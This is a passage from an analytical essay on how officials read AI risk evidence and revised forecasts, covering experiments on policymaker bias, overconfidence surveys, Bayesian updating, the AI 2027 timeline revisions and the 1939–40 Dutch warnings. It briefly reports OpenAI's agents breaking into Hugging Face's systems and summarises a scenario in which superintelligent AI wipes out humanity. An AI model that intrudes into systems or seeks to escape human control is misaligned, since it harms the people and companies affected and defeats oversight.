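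IGC's *Focusing behavioural economics on development professionals* reports that staff read the data much less accurately when it concerned minimum wages. The wage scenario was more complicated, which might explain part of the drop. But Banuri and colleagues also asked participants whether incomes should be more equal, and found that the bias followed participants' ideology, which the added complexity would not explain. The researchers offered no reward for correct answers, and concede that payment would probably have made participants more careful.

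Here too the Brazilian results differ. Hjort and colleagues found that officials did not, on average, interpret evidence to fit their existing views. A likely reason is that minimum wages divide left from right more reliably than preschool programmes do. The Brazilian officials also received a study's finding directly and did not have to work it out from a table. If these explanations are right, officials will read AI evaluations more selectively once parties take opposing sides on the technology, and less selectively when an evaluation states its conclusion plainly than when it presents a table of raw numbers.

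### Margins of error

An AI evaluation often rests on a small number of attempts. If a model completes an attack in 3 attempts out of 10, the best estimate of its success rate is 30%, but the true rate could easily be between about 7% and 65%. With 300 successes in 1,000 attempts, the estimate is still 30%, but the range is about 27% to 33%. An official who reads only "30%" would treat the two results alike.

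There is some evidence that officials pay too little attention to how precise a study's results are, though it is weaker than the evidence for a good-news bias. Vivalt and Coville varied the margins of error they showed participants and found signs that participants gave them too little weight, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of three versions of the analysis. Hjort and colleagues found that Brazilian officials changed their beliefs more after seeing a larger study, but a rough calculation suggested that the difference was smaller than it should have been.

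Small errors from ignoring the uncertainty in evidence can accumulate and make a person overconfident. Vivalt and Coville simulated a typical participant who reads six studies of one programme. Someone who updated correctly would be 95% sure that the programme's effect lay within a range 3.2 percentage points wide, but the typical participant's range would be only 2.2 points wide.

In another part of the study, however, 308 participants saw real results and divided money between programmes, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly chosen person's decision. Participants who saw a wide margin of error for a programme gave it 8.4 percentage points less. So they did notice the uncertainty, and it made them less willing to fund the programme. With AI, an official might believe a shaky warning almost as readily as a solid one, but use its uncertainty as a reason not to spend money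 on it.

Better presentation may help. In a follow-up, 877 people recruited online said how many tokens they would pay for studies of varying precision:

| | Most precise study | Least precise study |
|---|---|---|
| What correct updating implies | 40 tokens | 5 tokens |
| Offer when shown a 95% confidence interval | 22 tokens | 17 tokens |
| Offer when shown the sample size | 26 tokens | 15 tokens |

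Participants did somewhat better with sample sizes, though still badly. They also offered more for a 99% confidence interval than for a 95% interval that conveyed the same information, which suggests that many did not understand the intervals. The participants were members of the public, but officials without statistical training may not do much better. An institute can give officials a simpler clue to how much evidence is behind a percentage by writing "3 of 10 attempts" beside it.

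### How sure officials are to begin with

The largest body of evidence concerns overconfidence. For *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners while they attended defence colleges in Europe and North America. In most groups over 90% took part, so the sample is not mainly people with a special interest in forecasting.

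Each official estimated the chance that each of 30 to 40 statements was true. One statement was that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. When officials gave a statement a 90% chance, it was true 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Using words instead of numbers did not help much, as 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false.

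Friedman also calculated Brier scores, which are the average squared gap between each stated probability and the truth (1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one). Lower is better, and anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. The average official scored 0.28, and 68% of officials did worse than 0.25. The officials knew something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit to their scores. 96% would have scored better by being less certain of every answer.

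The size of the gap depends on the questions, since a survey full of surprising facts would make any confident person look overconfident. A second experiment largely avoids this problem. Some officials estimated the chance that the armed group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 such questions they added up to 110%. Officials apparently found it easier to imagine how a statement might be true than how it might be false. Officials who are asked in a briefing only whether a model could disable a water utility may therefore overestimate the chance that it could, and those asked only whether existing safeguards will hold may be too reassured. Asking half the officials the reverse question would reveal the problem.

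A little training improved officials' scores. A randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading how overconfident earlier participants had been, and scored 0.274 on average, compared with 0.291 for the others (lower is better). They still did worse than someone who answered 50% to every question. Each official took the survey only once, so it is unclear whether the benefit lasted.

Other studies have found the opposite fault, too much caution. Friedman cites an analysis by David Mandel and Alan Barnes that found it in 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit covering the Middle East. The subjects of the CIA's Cold War experiments were also too cautious. One explanation is that Friedman measured quick impressions, while the Canadian analysts were making forecasts as part of their job. Another is that people can be both too sure of an opinion and too slow to revise it, as in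 the deputy minister's case. A minister who reacts to an AI briefing between two other meetings is probably giving a quick impression, as people did in Friedman's survey.

Friedman advises officials who think something is likely to put its probability closer to 60% than to 90%. A minister who is 90% sure that AI poses no danger to the water supply should therefore raise the chance of danger from 10% to about 40%, and take it seriously. A colleague who is 90% sure of a disaster should lower that estimate to about 60%.

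### What American security officials believe about AI

None of these experiments used an AI forecast as evidence, but the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, has asked officials what they believe about AI. From 30 April to 15 July 2026, it surveyed 111 national security practitioners, including former under secretaries, retired generals and many people still in government. Mauro (2026) reports in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that 93% had worked on AI policy. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance* that nearly half serve or have served in the Defense Department.

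Most respondents expected systems resembling artificial general intelligence within a few years, and superintelligence soon afterwards. Over half thought the risk of a catastrophe from losing control of AI was at or above the level they considered acceptable. DiMolfetta reports that dozens saw at least a 10% chance that humans would lose control. Many also worried about defenders with few resources, such as water systems and rural power companies. These answers suggest that the respondents had already heard warnings about AI.

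Seventy percent of respondents said that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development. That level of agreement surprised Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, who usually finds less among people who build biological AI models or have laboratory experience. The respondents may know something from secret intelligence that the biologists do not. They may also share the tendency Friedman found to agree with whatever statement a survey gives them.

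The respondents are not a random sample of American officials. People who work on AI policy and are willing to answer 70 questions about it probably take the technology more seriously than their colleagues. Timing may also have affected the answers. The survey opened shortly after Anthropic announced Mythos and closed just before the news that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

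More importantly, IST asked these people only once. Its survey shows what they believed in mid-2026, but not whether they had changed their minds or what evidence had persuaded them. A respondent who expected AGI within three years may have held that view for a decade. Asking the same people the same questions again would show how far events such as the Hugging Face break-in had changed their views.

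### A workshop where few people moved

A three-hour online workshop in 2025 recorded forecasts before and after a discussion. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* describes the 11 participants as six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy. The experts had previously worked at places such as the Defense Department, the CIA and AI companies, so the workshop is weak evidence of how serving officials respond.

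Participants estimated the chance that a government-led project would build the first AI system to make AI research ten times faster, assuming that such a system appeared in the United States by 2035. Their estimates therefore don't show when they expected advanced AI to arrive.

The experts and forecasters first answered alone. They then saw one another's forecasts and reasons, followed by data on who had led 35 earlier American innovations, such as the atomic bomb and the computer. After a discussion, they gave their final answers, which averaged 34% overall, 40% among the experts and 28% among the forecasters.

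The organisers concluded that the workshop had little impact. They found that forecasts changed little on average, although eight participants wrote that the historical data had led them to raise their estimates. They also reported an R² of 0.9 between the first and final forecasts, meaning that differences in people's first answers accounted for about 90% of the differences in their final ones. R² does not measure whether the group as a whole moved, and would have been 1 if all 11 had raised their forecasts by 20 points. Participants did not become more certain either, as their 90% confidence intervals were about 49 percentage points wide at the start and 50 at the end.

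It may have been reasonable for participants to change their estimates only slightly. If all five categories of past technology were weighted equally, the historical data implied a 59% chance of a government-led project, with a range from 21% to 88%. Evidence this imprecise deserves limited weight, and participants with government experience probably knew much of the history already.

Discussion had been more useful in the experiment by Banuri and colleagues, who found that it may reduce some of the biases of aid staff. Someone who has worked out the correct reading of a table of results can show it to colleagues, but nobody at the workshop could show which forecast was correct for an event that might be ten years away. Going through the numbers together can therefore help a good deal when officials disagree about what an AI test found, but they may still disagree about what the next models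 will be able to do.

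## Why a forecast that keeps changing loses credit

Most people in that workshop stayed close to their first answers. Forecasters who change their answers in public run a different risk, because officials may conclude that the earlier forecast was worthless. Suppose the institute tells the deputy minister in January that an open model able to shut off a town's water is about 18 months away. In July it publishes a revised estimate of 24 months, so the expected date has slipped by a year in six months. The institute may be guessing or may have learned something, but some of the slippage would have happened even if it had learned nothing new.

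### How much a good forecast moves

A probability that responds to evidence has to change before the event is settled. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out by how much. They square each change in a forecaster's probability and add up the squares. If the forecaster follows Bayes' rule and eventually learns the answer, the expected total depends only on the starting probability p:

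expected sum of squared changes = p × (1 − p)

From a start of 30%, the total should average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21.

The proof is short. A rational forecaster cannot expect her own probability to rise or fall, because if she expected to be at 40% next month, she should be at 40% today. Her next probability, p′, therefore equals p on average, and it follows that:

average of (p′ − p)² = p(1 − p) − average of p′(1 − p′)

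p(1 − p) measures uncertainty, and it is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. The equation means that, on average, the squared change at each step equals the uncertainty that the step removes. Once the forecaster knows the answer, no uncertainty remains, so the squared changes add up, on average, to the uncertainty she started with.

How the news arrives makes no difference. Suppose the institute gives a 30% chance of an attack this year. If it learns nothing until December, it makes one large jump, to 100% or to 0%. If it runs a test in June that will move it either to 60% (with probability 1/3) or to 15% (with probability 2/3), it moves twice:

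| | Expected squared change in June | Expected squared change in December | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test in June | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Test in June | 0.045 | 0.165 | 0.21 |

A total of 0.21 allows many revisions. A forecaster who always moves in steps of 5 percentage points would need 84 of them on average to get from 30% to certainty. So a careful forecaster might well give an official dozens of small revisions.

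A forecaster who seldom revises is not necessarily careless either. A reply to the forum post *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* gives the example of someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over the next ten years. Her probability falls by only about a tenth of a percentage point each week that nothing happens, and it changes sharply only if the catastrophe occurs.

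Augenblick and Rabin turn their result into a test of whether a forecaster moves too much. If a rational forecaster starts at 50% on a question, the sum of their squared changes will exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time. To exceed it, a forecaster would have to swing between 30% and 70% about 17 times, so two or three reversals on a single question are very little evidence of excessive movement. The test is far more sensitive with many forecasts. The researchers applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found that these forecasters moved about 20% more than they should have. People who moved a lot on one question tended to do so on others, which suggests a habit and not just bad luck.

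Most public forecasts about advanced AI give a date instead of a probability, and no such limit applies to dates. Augenblick and Rabin prove that any sequence of revised dates could come from a rational forecaster who was uncertain enough. There is a limit only if the forecaster also publishes her uncertainty. The squared changes in her average date should then add up, in expectation, to her initial variance. A standard deviation of 10 years gives a variance of 100, which allows about 11 three-year revisions. A standard deviation of 2 years gives a variance of 4, and a single three-year revision contributes 9, more than twice the expected total. If a newspaper prints the date without the range, readers lack the information they need to judge the next revision.

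### Why arrival dates slip

A forecaster who has made no mistake will usually have to push a date back. Suppose that an AI system of a certain kind has a 10% chance of arriving in each year in which it has not arrived already. The median arrival date, before which the system is as likely as not to appear, is then t years away, where 0.9 to the power t equals 0.5. This gives t = 6.6. If the year passes and nothing happens, the chance in each remaining year is still 10%, so the median is still 6.6 years away:

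| Forecast made at the start of | Median arrival | Chance of arrival by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | mid-2031 | 47% |
| 2026 | mid-2032 | 41% |
| 2027 | mid-2033 | 34% |
| 2028 | mid-2034 | 27% |

A forecaster who has revised her forecast three times in the same direction looks like someone who keeps promising a breakthrough and being wrong, even though her view has stayed the same and may be correct.

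This is consistent with the rule that a rational forecaster cannot predict her own revisions, although it seems to break it. At the start, her average arrival date is 10 years away. There is a 90% chance that the first year is uneventful and the average moves one year later, and a 10% chance that the system arrives and the date moves nine years earlier. The expected changes cancel, since 0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9. Anyone who looks at forecasts of things that have not happened yet sees only the small delays, because the large move earlier comes only when the system arrives and the forecasts end.

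A forecast date can also slip by more than a year for each year that passes. Suppose the forecaster thinks the yearly chance of the event is equally likely to be 20% or 5%. Her median date is then about six years away. An uneventful year is more likely if the true chance is 5%, so after one she should give 5% more weight, which moves her median date almost a year and a half later.

The deputy minister therefore needs no explanation for six months of the institute's one-year slip, or perhaps a little more if the institute was unsure how fast models were improving. She should ask what caused the rest. If it was a new test showing that models were struggling with industrial control software, the revision is a reason to trust the institute more.

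### Signs of bad revising

The direction of a good forecaster's next revision should be hard to guess. If an institute raises its forecast of a test score every quarter, and anyone can predict the next increase, it is giving its evidence too little weight and should make the whole change at once.

Economists have a standard test for this, which Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2010), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, applied to forecasts of inflation and other economic figures. They took the average forecast of a group of professionals and estimated this equation:

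outcome − forecast = c + β × (forecast − previous forecast) + random error

If forecasters have used all the available information, their revisions should not help predict their errors, and β should be zero. A positive β means they moved in the right direction but not far enough, and a negative β means they overshot.

For American inflation between 1969 and 2010, β was 1.23. If the average forecast rose from 3% to 4%, inflation tended to come in at around 5.2%, about 1.23 points above the new forecast. By the formula for k in the previous section, forecasters gave new information a weight of 1 / (1 + 1.23), or about 0.45, when full information would have justified a weight of 1.

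The individual forecasters can still be rational. Each may see only part of the evidence, or see it imperfectly, and be right to respond cautiously, but the average of their forecasts then moves too slowly. Forecasters may also protect their reputations by holding back part of each revision to give clients a consistent story. Coibion and Gorodnichenko show that this would produce the same pattern in the data, but they doubt that it is the main cause, because they found similar results for consumers, who have no forecasting reputation to protect. The sluggishness also largely disappeared after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which nobody could miss.

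*Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2017) used the same kind of regression and found that individual forecasters typically over-react to news, even though the average forecast under-reacts. This fits the excess movement that Augenblick and Rabin found among individual geopolitical forecasters. If AI forecasts behave similarly, an official should discount a dramatic revision by one well-known expert, but expect a survey average that has begun to move to continue in the same direction.

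It is hard to establish whether they do behave similarly. The regression needs outcomes, so it would work for forecasts of AI test scores, which are settled within months, but not for forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, which have no outcome yet. A related check, which needs no outcomes, is whether each revision tends to be in the same direction as the one before. But it can mislead for arrival dates, because even a perfectly rational forecaster's dates move later year after year until the event occurs. It works better on forecasts of a quantity at a fixed time, such as the best score on a particular test at the end of next year.

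### How people judge a changed forecast

Weather forecasters have long worried about losing trust when they revise a forecast. *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2020) describes a storm in Washington State in October 2016. On a Wednesday, forecasters warned of historic, destructive winds that Saturday. By late Friday the danger was clearly receding, but they did not immediately downgrade the forecast. The extreme winds never came, and critics around the country accused the forecasters of gross exaggeration.

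To find out whether consistency is worth this price, Burgeno and Joslyn ran three experiments with psychology students. Each student advised schools on whether to close because of snow on a Wednesday, using one forecast from Monday and another from Tuesday. The students lost points for closing a school, and more points for keeping one open when six or more inches fell. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale:

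| Average trust when | Experiment 1 (363 students) | Experiment 2 (162) | Experiment 3 (158) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday's forecast matched Monday's | 3.21 | 3.32 | 3.40 |
| Tuesday's forecast differed | 3.07 | 3.12 | 3.05 |
| Tuesday's forecast was right | 3.35 | 3.42 | 3.45 |
| Tuesday's forecast was wrong | 2.93 | 3.03 | 3.00 |

Changing the forecast reduced trust somewhat in all three experiments, but being wrong reduced it more. In all three, students trusted a forecast that was revised and turned out right more than one that stayed the same and turned out wrong, though in the third the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

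The students also used revisions sensibly. In the first experiment, an extra inch in Tuesday's forecast raised their own estimate by 0.83 inches, and an extra inch in Monday's raised it by only 0.11. They took a change as a sign of uncertainty and became more careful. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was a safe 4 inches, they closed the school 9% of the time if Monday's forecast had been the same, but 23% if it had been different.

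In a follow-up study, *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust* (Burgeno and Joslyn, 2023), revising a forecast no longer reduced trust. In it, 398 students worked through 130 pairs of snow forecasts from historical records, with revisions as varied as those in real life. Each additional inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%, but each additional inch of revision reduced those odds by about 8%. One possible reason is that large revisions in these records often came with a high chance of heavy snow, when closing the school was clearly right. Half the students also saw the probability of six or more inches of snow. They trusted the forecasts slightly more than the others did (3.99 against 3.82) and made better decisions.

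These results should encourage forecasters, but officials who follow AI are much worse placed to judge a forecast than the students, who learned within seconds whether each one was right. An official who hears that AGI will arrive around 2030 cannot check this for years. If the forecast changes before then, she has no evidence of its accuracy to reassure her. In the experiments, students who did not yet know the outcome also trusted changed forecasts less, although the effect was small.

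People may also read too much into the direction of a revision. Hohle and Teigen (2015), cited by Burgeno and Joslyn, found that people expect a trend in forecasts to continue. If a forecast rises from 4 inches to 6, they expect the next one to be higher than 6. This is a mistake when the forecaster is rational, because her forecast of 6 inches already takes into account everything she knows about where the next one is heading. It may be correct for a group average, since such averages move slowly. An official who hears that one person has moved their AGI forecast from 2028 to 2030 should not assume that the next date will be 2032.

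### What the AI 2027 forecasters predicted

The most widely reported revision of an AI forecast concerns *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo. In the scenario, AI learns in 2027 to do all of a programmer's work and uses this ability to improve itself. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, follows later that year, and in one ending it wipes out humanity.

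Around the end of 2025 the group announced later dates. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported that the group's new model put fully autonomous coding in the 2030s and superintelligence in 2034, a delay of about three years. Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going "somewhat slower than the AI 2027 scenario". His own forecast was now "around 2030", with a lot of uncertainty. He added that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 when it published the scenario, and were now "a bit longer still".

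This last remark makes sense only if one separates three dates that a forecaster can honestly give for the same event. An invented forecast from early 2025 shows the difference:

| When AGI arrives | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 2027 | 10% |
| 2027 | 15% |
| 2028 | 13% |
| 2029 | 11% |
| 2030 | 9% |
| Later or never | 42%, with no single year above 8% |

The mode, or most likely single year, is 2027. The median is 2030, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%. The third date is that of the scenario, a story that a forecaster writes to show how events could unfold. She may set it in the most likely year, or in an earlier one to make readers think about a fast outcome. Someone with this forecast could truthfully call 2027 the most likely year while giving a 75% chance that AGI will not arrive by the end of that year.

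The Independent called 2027 the "most likely year" for AI to automate coding, which is a mode, and reported the later dates as a delay. It did not say whether "around 2030" was a mode or a median. If it was a median, the gap between 2027 and 2030 overstates how far Kokotajlo had changed his mind, because his median had been later than 2027 from the start. One of his co-authors, Eli Lifland, also had a median of around 2031 for AGI at one point, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

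The dates also refer to different achievements. Automated coding, AGI and superintelligence could arrive years apart, so a forecast of automated coding in 2027 followed by a later forecast of superintelligence in 2034 is not a seven-year revision.

Passing time explains some of the change but probably not all of it. The two publications were about eight months apart, and if the yearly chance of arrival were constant, that alone would have moved the median eight months later. Kokotajlo gave slow progress as the reason for the change. The group had compared events with its scenario, found them behind schedule and published the result. This is good forecasting practice, whatever one thinks of the original scenario.

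Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the community on Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, also pushed back their dates for AGI during 2025. They were all watching the same new models, so their agreement adds less evidence than independent forecasts would. The Metaculus date can also move when people join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind.

### How the White House reacted

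Some officials had made up their minds long before the revision. On 9 August 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong". Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reports that he called the situation "Goldilocks" because five large American companies were competing at the frontier and none had gained control. According to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Sacks argued that pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself rapidly and leave the others behind, but that the best models were close together and kept overtaking one another. He said they still depended on people to set their goals and check their work, and he called AGI overhyped.

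Sacks had a point about competition, but it was much too early to call a forecast for 2027 wrong. Nobody who expected AI to start improving itself in 2027 would have expected to see this by August 2025, so its absence was almost no evidence against the forecast. The closeness of the leading models was better evidence. Suppose models this close were 90% likely if no company was going to pull away, and 60% likely if one would do so two years later. Someone who had given a runaway leader a 20% chance should then have lowered it to about 14%, which is a real reduction but not enough to settle the question. Sacks did acknowledge that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change".

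Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, responded to the revision. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes him as angry that he had been "sold a bill of goods" (deceived). If Krishnan had taken 2027 to be the central forecast, his mistake is easy to explain, because the year was in the scenario's title and few readers of a dramatic story look up the probabilities behind it. But the revision did not show that anyone had deceived him, since forecasters who wanted to deceive officials would have had little reason to announce that events were running behind their scenario.

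Sacks's post also shows that the revision can explain little of the official disbelief, since he dismissed the pessimists at least three months before Kokotajlo's group announced its later dates. For an official who already thinks this way, a later date confirms his opinion. If officials update as selectively as some of the experiments on policymakers suggest, a forecast that moves earlier might not weaken that opinion.

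### Was the scepticism deserved?

Marcus, an emeritus professor of neuroscience at New York University and a longstanding critic of the AI industry's claims, argues that officials should never have believed the scenario. When it appeared, he called it "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and found the reasoning behind its predictions thin. He wrote that the story was conceivable, but that events were vastly more likely to take another course. He also thought it served as marketing for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise money more easily if investors think AGI is close. He says the White House took its ideas from popular podcasts that gave critics no chance to reply, and the country then built its AI policy and much of its economy around a myth.

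His point about probability is correct, but it applies to every detailed scenario. A story with ten steps, each 80% likely given the ones before, has only an 11% chance of coming true in full. That is a good reason for officials not to plan for the exact sequence of events, but they need to know how likely a similar outcome is by another route or a few years later, and the calculation doesn't show that.

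Marcus also overstates what the revision implies. He writes that AGI is not coming in Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, and that Kokotajlo now agrees with him that it probably will not arrive this decade. But a median at the start of 2030 means an even chance that AGI will have arrived by then. If the chance is the same in every year, a median four years away gives a 40% chance within three years, before Trump's term ends. Kokotajlo may be wrong, but his revision does not support the claim that the chance is negligible.

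The claim that the administration built its whole policy on *AI 2027* is hard to reconcile with the post by Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, who publicly rejected the scenario's central idea. Vice President Vance had mentioned the scenario, so it did reach people with power. Belief in rapid progress may have encouraged spending on data centres, as Shrishak and Birhane argue about the European Union, but people can hold that belief without accepting the scenario.

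The best part of Marcus's case concerns the lack of a track record. In April 2025 an official had no good way of knowing whether people who expected AGI within a few years were better at forecasting than those who expected it much later. Some evidence has since become available. Together with the AI Futures Project and the newsletter publisher AI Digest, Epoch AI checked forecasts that 421 people had made about AI at the end of 2025. About half of them expected machines that outperform people at every task by 2030. These were their median forecasts on the questions with a numerical answer:

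| | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning research tasks (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Correcting faults in software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybersecurity competition tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very difficult mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
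| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters predicted test scores well, and most of their large errors were underestimates. They underestimated both the cybersecurity results and the companies' revenue, whereas people who believed the industry's marketing would probably have overestimated them. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its own rating of the risk that its models help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and it did. They did overestimate how much the American public would worry about technology.

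This is the closest the forecasters have come to a reply, and it answers only part of the criticism. The participants had volunteered through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, and the AI Futures Project helped to write the analysis, so it had an interest in a good result. More importantly, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. Good forecasts of 2025 test scores are therefore almost no evidence for either side (a likelihood ratio of about 1) on the question that divides Marcus from Kokotajlo. Epoch AI explains why with the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, who expects AGI to take several decades. They disagree mainly about how much a high test score shows about the ability to do real work, not about how fast scores will rise.

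### Earlier again in 2026

In early 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and several other prominent forecasters moved their dates earlier. Anyone who had expected the dates to keep getting later, as they had in 2025, would have been wrong. The reversal also makes it harder to accuse the AI 2027 forecasters of holding back part of each revision, because that would have produced a series of changes in one direction. They could still be over-reacting to each new generation of models, as individual forecasters often do. Two changes of direction are too few to tell, and even a long series of dates would not show whether they over-react without the full range of their estimates.

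Asking the same people the same question again gives better evidence of whether opinion has changed, because newcomers cannot have caused the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports how AI experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding forecasting records) estimated AI's importance by 2040, first in summer 2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used a scale on which credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These modest rises do not show how much individuals disagreed. While 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 11% lowered it by more than a level.

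There are signs that this group updates its forecasts too slowly. In the 2026 survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours, with an 80% success rate. On 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. One case proves little, but it is what one would expect if the average forecast under-reacts to news.

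An official could easily mistake two separate forecasts for a revision of one. The median expert on the same survey's panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100 at all. A minister who had heard "around 2030" from Kokotajlo in December and 2050 from the panel in June might think the forecast had slipped by another 20 years, when different people had answered different questions. The Forecasting Research Institute required AGI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour, and asked when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Some people who expect AI to transform the economy by 2030 would still give a later date in answer to that question.

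By November 2026, the original scenario's date of 2027 was back in the headlines. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research. "As soon as" gives the early end of a range, a fourth kind of date, and is compatible with a median several years later. An official who compared it with Kokotajlo's "around 2030" would again see a revision that no forecaster had made.

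## Warnings whose dates passed: the Netherlands in 1940 and Israel in 1973

The Dutch government, from November 1939, and the Israeli government, in 1973, were warned of attacks on particular days that passed quietly, before an attack eventually came. A government that calls up soldiers or floods farmland for such a date loses money as well as confidence in its source. If the same source then gives a new date, the government has to decide whether to pay for those measures again. When forecasters moved their dates for AGI, no government had taken such measures because of the earlier date.

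### Major Sas and his source

Hans Oster was a colonel in the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, and wanted to overthrow Hitler. His close friend Gijsbertus Sas was the Dutch military attaché in Berlin, the embassy officer who reported on Germany's armed forces. *Majoor Sas en kolonel Oster* (Tigchelaar, 2005) describes how the two men repeatedly warned the Netherlands, with little effect.

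In late June 1939 Sas told The Hague that Germany would probably attack Poland in early September. It did, and his superiors complimented him. Later in September he concluded from the way German troops were regrouping that they would come through the Netherlands next. Neither the Dutch high command nor Oster agreed at first. Oster came to agree on 20 October, and on 7 November he told Sas that the attack would begin on the 12th.

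Sas took the night train home. The next morning he swore to General Reynders, the commander-in-chief, and three ministers that the date was correct. They told him they did not believe a word of it, although a similar warning had arrived from a British source. The government still took precautions. According to *Alle verloven in Nederland ingetrokken*, it cancelled all leave on 9 November, which sent about 40,000 soldiers back to their posts. It also decided to flood more than 5,000 hectares in front of the Grebbe line, a defensive position. About 2,000 people had to leave their homes, and the government bought their livestock.

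Germany did not attack on 12 November. Reynders had meanwhile telephoned the palace to stop Sas from seeing the queen, saying his stories would only make her nervous. Sas went back to Berlin the next day, and according to Tigchelaar he had no credibility left.

Oster had probably given Sas the date then in force, but Hitler changed it before Sas could pass it on. After Hitler heard reports on the weather and the railways, Keitel (1939), the chief of the German high command, signed an order on 7 November postponing the attack by three days. Over the next ten weeks he and his colleague Alfred Jodl issued eleven more orders delaying it, the last on 13 January. Under a timetable of 29 November, Hitler would set the date five days ahead and could still call off the attack until 11 p.m. the night before. Even an honest source inside German intelligence would therefore name the wrong day most of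 the time.

### How much a missed date should count

The Dutch had some reason to distrust Sas's source. On 9 November, the day after Sas met the ministers, a German squad kidnapped two British agents at Venlo, on the Dutch border. German intelligence had lured them into talks with supposed plotters against Hitler. A Dutch lieutenant who was with them, and who had recently been Sas's assistant, was fatally wounded. Sas's informant, whom he refused to name, was also supposedly a German officer who hated Hitler. The general staff came to suspect that the Germans were using Sas to spread confusion.

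A failed date is evidence against a source only to the extent that an honest source would have given the right date. Suppose the Dutch command is initially 80% sure that its source is honest (odds of 4 to 1) and assumes that a dishonest source's dates always fail. Each failed date then multiplies the odds of honesty by the probability that an honest source's date would fail.

If the command realises that the Germans keep postponing, it might expect an honest source to miss 80% of the time. After ten misses the odds are:

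4 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.43, or a probability of 30%

If it forgets about postponement and expects an honest source to miss only 20% of the time, two misses are enough to destroy its trust:

4 × 0.2² = 0.16, or a probability of 14%

The German orders suggest that 80% was, if anything, too low. About a dozen dates passed before the attack went ahead, although most were only the earliest day it could begin. A source who accurately passed on every date would have missed about 12 times in 13, and ten misses would then leave the command 64% confident in him. The Hague could not have known that miss rate at the time. It also may not have counted ten misses, since Tigchelaar mentions only two dates from Sas that failed, the one in November and another in December.

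The source's honesty mattered less once there was evidence that did not come from him. In January 1940 two German majors made a forced landing in Belgium with a briefcase full of maps and attack plans, and the Belgians told the Dutch. Reynders was certain that the plans were another German trick. Sas reported from Berlin that they were real, but this made no impression. Reynders's theory could explain any evidence, since he could treat a more convincing document as a more careful trick. To test it, he needed to ask what the Germans would have done differently if they really were coming, a question the radar lieutenant at Pearl Harbor also failed to ask.

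On 3 April 1940, in his next important warning, Sas reported that Germany was about to invade Denmark and Norway, which it did on 9 April. If an honest source was eight times as likely as a dishonest one to get this right, the high command's confidence that the source was honest should have risen from 30% to 77%. A cautious officer might have judged an honest source only twice as likely to get it right, since a deceiver might reveal a true secret to build trust for a later lie. Confidence would then have risen to 46%. The high command had this warning, one of its best pieces of evidence about the source, but the foreign minister, who most needed it, never saw the telegram with the details because it went missing in The Hague.

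### The evening of 9 May

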